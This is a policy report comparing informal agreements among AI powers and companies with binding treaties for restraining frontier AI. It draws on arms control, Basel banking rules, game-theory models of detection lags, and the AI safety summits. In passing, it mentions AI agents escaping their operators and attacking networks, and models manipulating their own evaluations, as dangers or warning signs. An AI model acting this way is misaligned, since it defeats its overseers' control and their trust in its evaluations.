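# Informal agreement among the leading AI powers or a treaty: how to choose between them for steering advanced AI

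## What informal consensus and treaties are

Governments and companies can agree to restrain advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. The few people who control the technology can reach an informal understanding, or states can conclude a legally binding treaty. States have used both for decades in arms control, trade, finance and environmental protection, and most of the theory about when to use each comes from those fields.

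*Informal elite consensus* is a shared understanding, not legally binding, among the few leaders, companies and experts who control or closely advise on advanced AI. It can be a signed statement or a conversation between two presidents that produces no text. *Treaty-based multilateralism* is coordination among three or more states under general rules that bind them in international law. Companies do not normally join treaties, so a state that joins one must make the companies under its jurisdiction comply, usually through a domestic statute. Either kind of agreement would restrain *frontier AI*, which means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work to build their successors.

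Advocates of such agreements worry about loss of control, misuse and racing. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it or undo the damage. Misuse means that people do serious harm with a system that works as designed. Natorski (2025) recounts in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the declaration of the 2023 AI Safety Summit named cybersecurity and biotechnology among the areas of concern. Racing means that a developer or state skimps on safety because it expects a rival to pull ahead if it waits, which makes both other risks worse. No party can remove that pressure by holding back alone, but a small number of parties could remove it together. Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a few private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what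 safeguards and when to release it, while states keep power over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves. Most of that state power over frontier AI lies with the United States and China. The United States has jurisdiction over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and it can restrict exports at chokepoints in the AI chip supply chain, which the literature review *International AI Institutions* cites as an example of national rules with direct effects abroad. China's foreign ministry spoke in May 2026 of "two major AI powers", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

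### Two separate questions

Agreements differ in whether they are legally binding and in how many parties take part. Arguments over informal and formal agreements tend to confuse these two differences, but they vary independently. History has examples of both binding and non-binding agreements among few parties and among many.

| | Few take part | Many take part |
|---|---|---|
| **Not legally binding** | Group of Seven (G7): seven wealthy democracies coordinate policy with no founding treaty | Helsinki Final Act, 1975: thirty-five states accept principles on security, borders and human rights |
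| **Legally binding** | US–Soviet arms control treaties: two states limit their nuclear weapons | Montreal Protocol, 1987: nearly every state phases out chemicals that deplete the ozone layer |

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) includes all four examples and sorts them by legal form alone. This report adds the columns for number.

AI agreements so far are mostly in the top row. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026), which President Trump called "morally binding", belongs at the top left, as do the understandings that the United States and China have announced. The AI Safety Summit declaration belongs at the top right. The Council of Europe's AI convention is an attempt at the bottom right. The bottom left, a binding bargain among a few, has no obvious AI example yet. Even the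 texts with global ambitions have had a narrow membership. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while about a hundred states were party to none.

Informal elite consensus and treaty-based multilateralism are in opposite corners of this table, so they differ in both legal form and number of parties. If one turns out to be faster or firmer than the other, the cause could be either difference or a mixture of the two.

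### What makes a promise binding

"Binding" is itself a compound of several things. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues break legal form down into three scales:

- *Obligation* is the degree to which a commitment binds a state in law, so that the general rules and procedures of international law apply to what the state does under it.
- *Precision* is how exactly the rules define the conduct that they require, permit or forbid.
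- *Delegation* is the authority that the parties give to third parties to apply and interpret the rules, settle disputes and perhaps write further rules.

An agreement can be high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but the parties delegated almost nothing. The 1985 ozone convention was binding, but its wording was mostly general or merely urged states to act; the precise rules came two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Agenda 21, a plan for sustainable development that states adopted in Rio in 1992, has highly elaborate norms but no legal obligation. If each scale is either high or low, there are eight combinations, ranging from the World Trade Organization's intellectual property rules, which are high on all three scales, to the G7, which is low on all three.

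We therefore can't infer much about what an AI agreement would require from the fact that it is a treaty. States could ratify a duty to take "appropriate measures" on AI safety and be bound to almost nothing. A few companies could agree, without any legal obligation, to a compute threshold (a limit on the number of computing operations used to train a model) and let an outside inspector check it. This agreement would be informal but precise, and it would delegate a modest role to the inspector.

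Abbott and colleagues deliberately exclude stringency, compliance and enforcement by a sovereign from their definition. They exclude stringency because a conference declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty. They exclude compliance because a definition of law that included obedience would make it impossible to test whether law increases obedience. And they don't require a sovereign who can punish offenders because virtually no international institution would meet that standard. So even if nobody can force a great power to keep a treaty, the treaty can still be law under their definition. They don't claim that more legalization is better.

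### How a state becomes bound, and how it leaves

A treaty passes through several stages, and a state that completes one may never reach the next. Negotiators first agree on a text. A state's *signature* then shows that it approves the text and intends to proceed. If ratification is still required, signing does not bind the state to the treaty's main duties, but the state must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. *Ratification* is the state's formal consent to be bound, often after a vote in its legislature. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present. *Entry into force* is the date from which the treaty binds the states that have ratified it, and multilateral treaties commonly require a minimum number of ratifications first.

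The gaps between these dates can be long. The European Union signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024 and ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the general rules for treaties, opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980, after thirty-five states had ratified it (Lipson, 1991). Lipson's article, *Why are some international agreements informal?*, remains a standard starting point on the choice between informal agreements and treaties.

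*Withdrawal* ends a state's obligations under a treaty. Many treaties set a procedure for it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, requires three months' notice and a statement of reasons. Lipson adds that a state can always leave in practice, whether or not the treaty provides for it. A withdrawal clause makes leaving a public act with a date and, usually, a waiting period during which the other parties can respond. An informal understanding has no such stages. It begins when the parties believe they have one, and it can end without any announcement.

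The SALT II agreement on nuclear missiles shows how a promise made in a treaty can become an informal one. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1979. The United States never ratified it, but for several years both countries limited their largest weapons under the treaty even though it was not in force. In March 1981 the State Department said the country "would not undercut" the agreement if the Soviets did the same. The administration argued over that position for another year before President Reagan publicly endorsed it, and Congress and the courts did not have to honour it. Reagan restated the commitment in June 1985, while accusing the Soviet Union of irreversibly breaching the agreement by flight-testing a second new type of intercontinental missile.

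### Why states choose informality

According to Lipson, a treaty by long convention makes a promise more credible because the state stakes its national reputation on it. States choose an informal agreement when they would rather not stake their reputation, or not do so visibly. Lipson finds that they might prefer this because they can make informal agreements quickly and quietly, revise or even renounce them as circumstances change, and avoid ratification and the domestic fight it may bring.

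Informal agreements can still cover serious matters. Lipson's example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which the United States and the Soviet Union settled informally. As part of the settlement, the United States secretly assured the Soviet Union that it would remove its missiles from Turkey. President Kennedy could hardly have kept that assurance secret if he had put it to the Senate.

The vagueness that makes such bargains easy to strike also leaves room for dispute about what they forbid. American and Israeli intelligence agencies have exchanged information for decades under informal accords, beginning with a secret agreement in 1951, and have also spied on each other to some extent. Lipson asks how either side could tell a serious violation from "normal cheating". Written accords reduced the ambiguity but did not remove it. Companies that promised each other to limit how fast AI capabilities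 advance would likewise have to work out what separates ordinary research from a breach.

Some of the advantages on Lipson's list, however, depend as much on having few parties as on informality. *International AI Institutions* notes that clubs such as the G7, the G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) can often set policy more quickly because their members already agree to some extent. The OECD is a formal organisation with a founding treaty, so a lack of legal status cannot explain its speed. Secrecy also depends on numbers. Two governments can keep a bargain quiet, but the thirty-five that met at Helsinki could not have hidden theirs. Revision is easy when two leaders can settle it by telephone, but changing a non-binding declaration among a hundred states still requires all hundred to accept the new text.

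Ratification can be an obstacle even for the smallest group, because the requirement comes from a treaty's legal form. SALT II had only two parties and still failed at ratification. More parties can make ratification harder, since a treaty that needs thirty-five ratifications has to wait on the politics of thirty-five countries.

Designers can therefore decide separately how many states to admit. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal point out in *Rational Design* that the World Trade Organization and the World Health Organization seek very wide memberships, while the OECD deliberately restricts its own. A binding treaty among three or four states would keep much of the speed that people credit to informality. However, the review attributes the speed of clubs to their members being aligned, and small groups are often but not always aligned. The United States and China are a group of only two, yet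 in September 2026 Trump described AI as a race between them with no "second place" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### What "multilateral" adds

Ruggie, in *Multilateralism* (1992), defines multilateralism as a kind of institution in which three or more states conduct their relations according to "generalized" principles. These "specify appropriate conduct for a class of actions", regardless of the parties' particular interests or the circumstances of the case. Having three or more parties is therefore not enough to make an agreement multilateral.

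Ruggie's counterexample is the trade system of Nazi Germany. From 1934 the economics minister, Hjalmar Schacht, negotiated with each trading partner separately over which goods to exchange, in what quantities and at what price. The system covered many countries and could in principle have covered the whole world, but it had no common rule. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade regime, states also negotiated many tariff cuts in pairs, but the most-favoured-nation rule extended each cut to all the other members. That made the regime multilateral. The same distinction applies to security. In an alliance, state A promises to defend B against C. In a collective security system, A also promises to defend C against B, because the promise covers aggression by any state.

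Ruggie's definition separates AI proposals that look alike. If the United States and China each agreed to cancel one particular training run, and the United States then made different deals with Britain and France, these deals would involve four states but would not be multilateral. A rule that no member may train a model above a stated compute threshold without inspection would qualify, because it would apply to any member that came near the threshold. A treaty between only the United States and China would not qualify, however binding it was, because multilateralism requires at least three states.

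Ruggie draws two corollaries. The first is that members treat the matter as indivisible, so a breach anywhere concerns all of them. The second is that they come to expect what the political scientist Robert Keohane calls diffuse reciprocity, in which benefits roughly balance out in total and over time. A bilateral deal would instead balance each exchange as it happens. Because multilateralism demands a lot of states, Ruggie expects it to be rarer than its alternatives. *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* describes the postwar version as having relatively low barriers to joining, though there was always some requirement for admission.

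Ruggie's definition does not require legal obligation. States can coordinate under non-binding general principles, and in AI they mostly have. Natorski, who adopts the definition, describes states negotiating and carrying out soft law, meaning norms without full legal force. The words "treaty-based" add the requirement of legal obligation.

### Four tests

Anyone choosing between the two forms, or judging a proposal of either kind, can apply four tests. *Speed* is the time from a first proposal to a working restraint, relative to the pace of frontier AI. *Epistemic independence* is decision-makers' ability to learn the facts from sources that the regulated parties do not control. *Legitimacy* is the right to make rules for others, as distinct from the power to make them. *Effectiveness* is how much an agreement changes what companies and states do.

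## Decide what the agreement has to achieve

An AI agreement can be anything from a promise to phone a rival after an accident to a promise to stop building more capable systems. A party gives up almost nothing by phoning, but by stopping it gives up an advantage that the rival might then take. Anyone choosing between an informal agreement and a treaty therefore needs to decide first what the agreement should achieve, and to ask whether a party would gain by secretly breaking its promise.

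### Four aims of rising difficulty

| Aim | What each party promises | Gain from secretly breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | To tell the others when an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does | Usually small |
| Sharing safety standards | To publish its safety tests and use common ones | Small, unless the standard slows development |
| Pacing the frontier | To advance frontier AI more slowly than it could, without stopping | Large: a lead over those who comply |
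| Halting above a limit | To build nothing beyond an agreed level of capability or computing power | Largest: sole possession of such systems |

A hotline for incidents is mostly self-enforcing. If an AI agent escapes its operators in one country and attacks computer networks in another, both governments want the warning to arrive. But a government may be tempted to stay silent when a report would reveal a secret project or embarrass a leading national company, so voluntary reporting will probably miss some of the incidents that the other side would most like to hear about. Lonergan (2026) discusses confidence-building between the United States and China in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

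Countries have nothing to gain from breaking some promises. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, each country thought the policy wise for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and they negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. Such a promise needs no inspections, but it changes little because both countries would have behaved the same way without it.

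A common safety standard works rather like a rule about which side of the road to drive on. Once most developers report test results in one format, a developer that uses another only makes its own results harder to compare. Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues (2025) look for common ground of this sort in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can have a national security interest in AI safety without trusting China, sharing frontier models with it or slowing its own development. However, a standard that requires three months of testing before each release is really a pacing agreement, because a developer that skips the tests gains three months.

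Under an agreement to pace or halt AI development, a party that cheats gains a lead over everyone who complies. A halt is easier to define than a pace, since any training run above the limit breaks it, whereas parties to a pacing agreement must first decide how fast is too fast. But a cheat can also gain more under a halt, and the opportunity lasts longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines what would have to hold for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. In that plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040, which would give each side five years to cheat.

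An informal understanding may be enough to set up a hotline or a common test format. An agreement to limit the pace of AI development, or to halt it, needs some way to make a country worse off if it cheats.

### How fast the others must discover a breach

A simple model shows what that takes. Suppose that two parties choose each month whether to restrain their AI development or race. Each party's monthly payoff, in arbitrary units, depends on both choices:

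| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 5 | 1 |

In any single month, a party does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Yet both would rather hold back together, for 3 each, than race together, for 1 each. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Repetition can change the outcome, because a party that cheats today may pay for it later. Suppose that a party which races in secret escapes discovery for *n* months, and that once its rival finds out, both race for ever. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a party gives to next month relative to this one. A payoff two months away then has weight *d*², and so on. The party compares two streams of payoffs:

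1. If it keeps its promise, it receives 3 every month. The total is 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, which equals 3 / (1 − *d*).
2. If it cheats, it receives 5 in each of the *n* months before discovery. These are worth 5(1 − *d*ⁿ) / (1 − *d*).
3. After discovery it receives 1 every month. Those months are worth *d*ⁿ / (1 − *d*) today, because they start *n* months from now.
4. It keeps its promise if the first total is at least as large as the other two together. Multiplying everything by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*ⁿ) + *d*ⁿ, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*ⁿ.
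5. Rearranging gives *d*ⁿ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a party that cheats gains each month before discovery, and the denominator is what it loses each month once its rival starts to race too. *d*ⁿ is the weight that a party gives today to the month of discovery, so to keep its promise it must care at least half as much about that month as about the present one. If the *detection lag* (the time between a breach and its discovery) is one month, *d* must be at least 0.50. The minimum rises to 0.84 for a lag of four months and 0.94 for twelve. A government with a *d* of 0.9 would keep its promise if the lag were six months and break it if the lag were seven.

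Legal form does not appear in this condition. A treaty could add a penalty, as Lipson's account of reputation implies, but that penalty would also take effect only after the breach was discovered. Suppose a party has a *d* of 0.94 and loses a further 10 units if exposed as a treaty-breaker, twice what it gains from a month of racing alone. The longest detection lag at which it still keeps its promise rises only from 11 months to 13. In this model, fast detection matters more than legal form. A treaty may speed up detection by creating a right to inspect, but an informal agreement that lets inspectors in would speed it up just as much.

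### What the simple model leaves out

Real inspectors might never find a breach, so Gan, an economist, replaces the fixed lag with a monthly chance of discovery. In his main example, two countries pause while one is six months behind, and the country behind would need twelve months of secret work to catch up. Monitoring deters that country from cheating if the chance of discovery within those twelve months is about 32 per cent, because it would lose so much if discovered. If it cheated anyway, it would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. Monitoring at that level might satisfy a government that trusts its rival to calculate correctly, but a more nervous government would want a much higher chance of discovery.

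Detecting a breach in time also gets harder as a pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing while capabilities stand still, so a country that starts cheating later needs less time to catch up. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Discovering a breach in time therefore takes more and more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The mechanism is more general, so a detection standard that suits the first year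 of a pause may be too slow for the third.

#### A decisive lead

Countries can punish a violation by racing only if the race is still on. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the standard repeated game goes on indefinitely, whereas the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can substitute for people at most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks) would happen once and end the game. In their version it may arrive in any round, and the less likely further rounds are, the less effective it is to threaten punishment in them.

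In the worked example, a very patient party, with a *d* of 0.99, keeps its promise even if the detection lag is 68 months. Suppose each month also brings a 10 per cent chance that someone ends the contest, and cheating does not affect the outcome. The party's effective *d* then falls to 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, and the longest lag at which it keeps its promise falls to six months. If cheating also makes the cheat more likely to win, the lag must be shorter still.

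Even if a lead gained by cheating does not end the contest, it can last beyond the punishment. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can pace their development to match progress in safety research, or race ahead of it and risk a disaster that ends both their profits. Each firm sees its rival's capabilities only after a lag. If safety research advances at half the speed of all-out development, a firm that cheats for twelve months before it is discovered builds a lead equal to six months of racing. Its rival can then race too, but cannot take that lead away.

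In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether pacing survives depends on the risk of disaster. At low risk, pacing fails however short the detection lag, because firms do better by racing forever than by pacing forever. At intermediate risk, pacing holds only if the lag is below a cutoff. At high risk, it can hold whatever the lag, because the danger itself deters firms from cheating. Mutual racing remains possible at every lag, so good monitoring can make pacing possible but can't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company, could shorten the lag by tracking models before their release.

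In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the same two economists find a drawback to transparency. If firms are too slow to learn that a rival has decided to stop, neither may ever stop, in which case disaster is certain. But with faster news, each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. When firms only partly trust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement to stop immediately, and only a larger improvement restores it.

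#### Punishment that nobody wants to carry out

In the worked example, a party that discovers cheating gets 1 by racing and 0 by continuing to restrain itself, so its threat to race is credible. If racing were dangerous enough, it would prefer to wait. Great danger therefore gives both countries a reason to sign, but it can also weaken the threat that deters cheating. Gan tests this with a scenario in which a full race from the start carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leading country would then rather let its rival catch up than race, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating at first. The threat becomes credible only after about six months, once safety research during the pause has made a race less dangerous.

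An agreement is harder to sustain with more parties. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) attributes this to the fact that a party keeps its whole gain from cheating but bears only a share of the harm. Suppose that racing earns a developer 10 and does harm worth 16, spread evenly among all developers. With two developers, the cheat bears 8 of the harm and gains a net 2. With ten, it bears 1.6 and gains a net 8.4. Punishment is also harder to target in a large group, because a general return to racing hurts the parties that kept their word as much as the one that cheated. Dasdan judges AI less favourable to coordination than successful past arms control on most of the eight dimensions he compares, though his assessment is qualitative.

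### Do the United States and China face this dilemma?

All of this assumes that a party does best by racing while its rival holds back, which many theorists dispute. If a party would probably destroy itself too by racing, it might prefer to hold back as long as its rival does. The game is then a *stag hunt*, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help, and the rabbit if not. Babic and Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), argue that global AI competition resembles a stag hunt more than a race, and that part of the "stag" is jointly preventing mistakes such as an escalatory spiral.

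*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates how high the risk must be for a side to do better by pausing than by building when its rival pauses. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss if AI escapes control and *p* the chance of that loss for whoever builds first. If the rival pauses, building is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* and pausing is worth 0, so pausing is better when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50 per cent if the loss is as large as the prize, 10 per cent if it is nine times as large and 1 per cent if it is ninety-nine times as large. Above the threshold, a treaty does not strictly need enforcement, because neither side wants to break it once it is sure the other will pause. The hard part is giving each side that assurance. One reader replied that an individual leader who hopes AI will prevent death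 from ageing might value winning much more than the essay supposes.

Abraham and colleagues reach a similar division by a different method. They compare the shared harm from reckless development with the gain a country can expect if it accelerates while its rival does not. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, and that accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent. The expected gain is then 20. If both countries estimate the shared harm from acceleration at less than 20, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they estimate it at more than 20, mutual caution is stable.

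Payoffs can even make mutual racing look desirable. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe developers earn 2 each and two safe ones only 1. The players face a dilemma only when the accumulated risk of disaster is counted. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual caution is therefore better only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent.

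*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Part II, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier*, adds that the constraints can take forms that outsiders can verify and audit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel and colleagues, 2026) also finds conditions under which self-interest favours a moratorium on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues' summary of the paper, *The Selfish Moratorium*, quotes the American Enterprise Institute's opposing view that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

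The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes a stronger case against restraint. It argues that both countries will race even though they know the technology is unsafe, because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. Shared risk alone does not imply this. A country that puts enough weight on avoiding its own destruction will prefer a mutual pause, even if its rival would be destroyed too. The argument is much stronger if each country expects the other to race anyway, because even in a stag hunt, racing is the best response to a rival that races.

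At least two company heads have expressed the preferences of players in a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Neither man speaks for a government, and such a statement is easy to make as long as nobody can offer the speaker the deal.

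#### Agreement without trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, tries to design an agreement that works without trust. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, would have the two countries agree on early warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself or increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations. When the signs appear, specified development steps would slow or pause. The parties would not have to negotiate a permanent limit on the pace of development. Wagman asks only that cheating be detectable and carry consequences serious enough to make compliance rational, which is the condition derived above. However, a government that wants to keep going could conceal the warning signs as well as the development work. She acknowledges that evaluators inside companies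 do not settle how Washington would know what Beijing is doing.

The US and Chinese governments often describe each other as the problem. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) reports Trump's warning that regulating AI would help China. When Amodei called for global pacing in September 2026, he said it would require cooperation with China, but that the United States should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called his remarks a "Cold War playbook". An article in China-US Focus uses the prisoner's dilemma to blame the problem on Washington's shift from "hitting the brakes" to "stepping on the gas".

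Such statements are partly bargaining, but they expose a weakness in the case for rational restraint. Abraham and colleagues assume both countries see the same risks and rewards. If Chinese leaders see talk of safety as a way to contain China, they will discount American warnings and expect the United States to keep racing.

The two countries may not gain equally from restraint. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. In the worked example, suppose the country behind gets 2 from mutual restraint instead of 3. The condition for that country becomes *d*ⁿ ≥ 0.75, and with a detection lag of four months it needs a *d* of 0.93 rather than 0.84. The terms of a deal therefore affect how much monitoring it needs.

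A close race doesn't solve this problem, because it gives countries more reason to sign an agreement but also makes the agreement harder to maintain. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, because it preserves the balance of power. But near equals have less time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, a country six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

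Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be "near impossible" but that Trump and Xi "do not need to go that far". She said they need only create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. That could be enough for a hotline or shared safety tests, but a pacing agreement would still need a way for each country to find out in time if the other cheated.

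## How informal understandings work and where they fail

No court can enforce an informal understanding, so the parties need other reasons to keep it, usually reputation, reciprocity, peer pressure and the threat of law.

A party that expects to make more deals has a *reputation* to protect, but this restrains it only if others can tell when it breaks its word, which vague wording makes hard. With *reciprocity*, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each party holds back because the others would otherwise stop holding back. *Peer pressure* works best in small groups that meet often, where an official or executive has to explain to colleagues why a promised step has not happened. The *threat of law* leads companies to accept a voluntary code because legislators might otherwise impose stricter rules, but the threat disappears once legislators make clear that they won't.

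For decades, governments have relied on these forces to sustain large informal arrangements. Two of these arrangements, on nuclear weapons and bank capital, are closely relevant to AI.

### Nuclear cuts by announcement

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle rather than against distant cities, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar cuts, and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, extended them in January 1992. In July 1992 Bush reported that the United States had finished withdrawing the weapons. Koch's case study *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992* (2012) says a small group of officials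 prepared the American package in about three weeks. The two countries did not negotiate a text, ratify anything or inspect each other.

The initiatives worked quickly largely because each government wanted to make its own cuts anyway. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so American nuclear artillery in Germany could reach only countries that were no longer enemies. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, both governments had reason to fear that someone would steal or seize Soviet warheads scattered across the republics. A few hidden artillery shells would have given either side little advantage, so neither needed to catch cheating quickly.

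Russia reported in 2000 that it had almost finished its reductions, but nobody outside Russia could count the warheads. In 2004 a senior State Department official, Stephen Rademaker, said there was concern that Russia had not kept all its commitments. Russia's foreign ministry replied that the cuts had been goodwill gestures, not obligations. In 2020 the State Department concluded that Russia was not keeping all of its pledges. By then Russia's conventional forces had weakened relative to NATO's, so its tactical nuclear weapons had become more valuable to it than in 1991. The pledges included no procedure for settling the dispute, or even for deciding whether they were commitments.

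A president could start a similar exchange on AI in one evening, for instance by announcing that the country's armed forces would keep AI out of some class of decisions. This approach is much less promising for slowing AI development, because a country that slows down first, hoping its rival will follow, gets the worst payoff in the prisoner's dilemma if the rival doesn't.

### Bank rules without a treaty

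The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors. The central bank governors of ten leading economies set it up at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed and left foreign banks with losses. Under its charter, the committee's decisions have no legal force, but members promise to write its standards into their national rules.

The Basel Committee's first accord, in 1988, required internationally active banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is the bank's own funds, which absorb losses before depositors lose anything. Only about a dozen countries had agreed to the rule, but more than a hundred eventually adopted it, in large part to protect their banks' access to foreign markets. The United States and Britain had reached their own agreement on capital in January 1987, and foreign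 banks knew they might have trouble expanding in New York and London if they fell short of its standard. The informal accord therefore relied on pressure from two governments, and national law then made the rule binding on banks.

Basel II, agreed in 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely their borrowers were to default. Supervisors had to approve the models, but a bank that rated its loans as safer needed less capital. When American regulators tried the new rules on banks' data, the capital requirement of the median bank fell by 26 per cent. In 2013 the Basel Committee published the results of asking banks in different countries to assess identical hypothetical portfolios. Their assessments differed enough to move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10 per cent to as little as 8 or as much as 12. Basel II shows that a precise numerical limit can become less strict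 and less consistent when the regulated party measures the quantity that goes into it. It did little to cause the 2008 financial crisis in the United States, however, because American banks had barely begun to use it.

The committee responded by limiting how far a bank's own models could lower its requirement. Under rules agreed in 2017, the risk-weighted total from those models must be at least 72.5 per cent of the total from the standard formula. Since 2012 the committee has also sent teams of supervisors to assess one another's national rules and published the grades. In 2014 it rated the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The grade was embarrassing, but the committee had no further sanction to apply. The United States, Britain and the European Union all missed its January 2023 deadline for the final reforms. So peer pressure among supervisors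 who have met for half a century has spread common rules, but it was not enough to make the largest members meet the deadline when their own banks objected.

### From Bletchley to Paris

AI diplomacy began with the Bletchley Declaration. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They committed to study the risks together and meet again, but the declaration did not require any company to do anything. Its main achievement was to get both AI powers to describe the danger in the same words. It also led to a regular international scientific report on AI safety.

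In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made more specific promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, with thresholds above which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

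On paper, this is a promise to stop, but every company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, much as banks estimated their own risks under Basel II. A company can also rewrite its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision saying it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Reciprocity here weakens the promise, since one company's lapse can release the others from it.

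Companies have a mixed record on the simplest duty, which is to publish a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve companies with published policies, some of which were not among the original sixteen. xAI had only a draft by the February 2025 deadline and finished it in August. That same month, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March before publishing full safety information. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. No body had the job of deciding who was right, so the accusation came from legislators and campaigners and had no formal result.

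At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the delegates against excessive regulation, and the British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. An informal process can quickly lose its most important member. The United States faced few consequences for refusing because it had no earlier obligation to withdraw from, and once its policy changed, the Seoul commitments had no sponsor with an interest in enforcing them.

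### The call to pace the frontier

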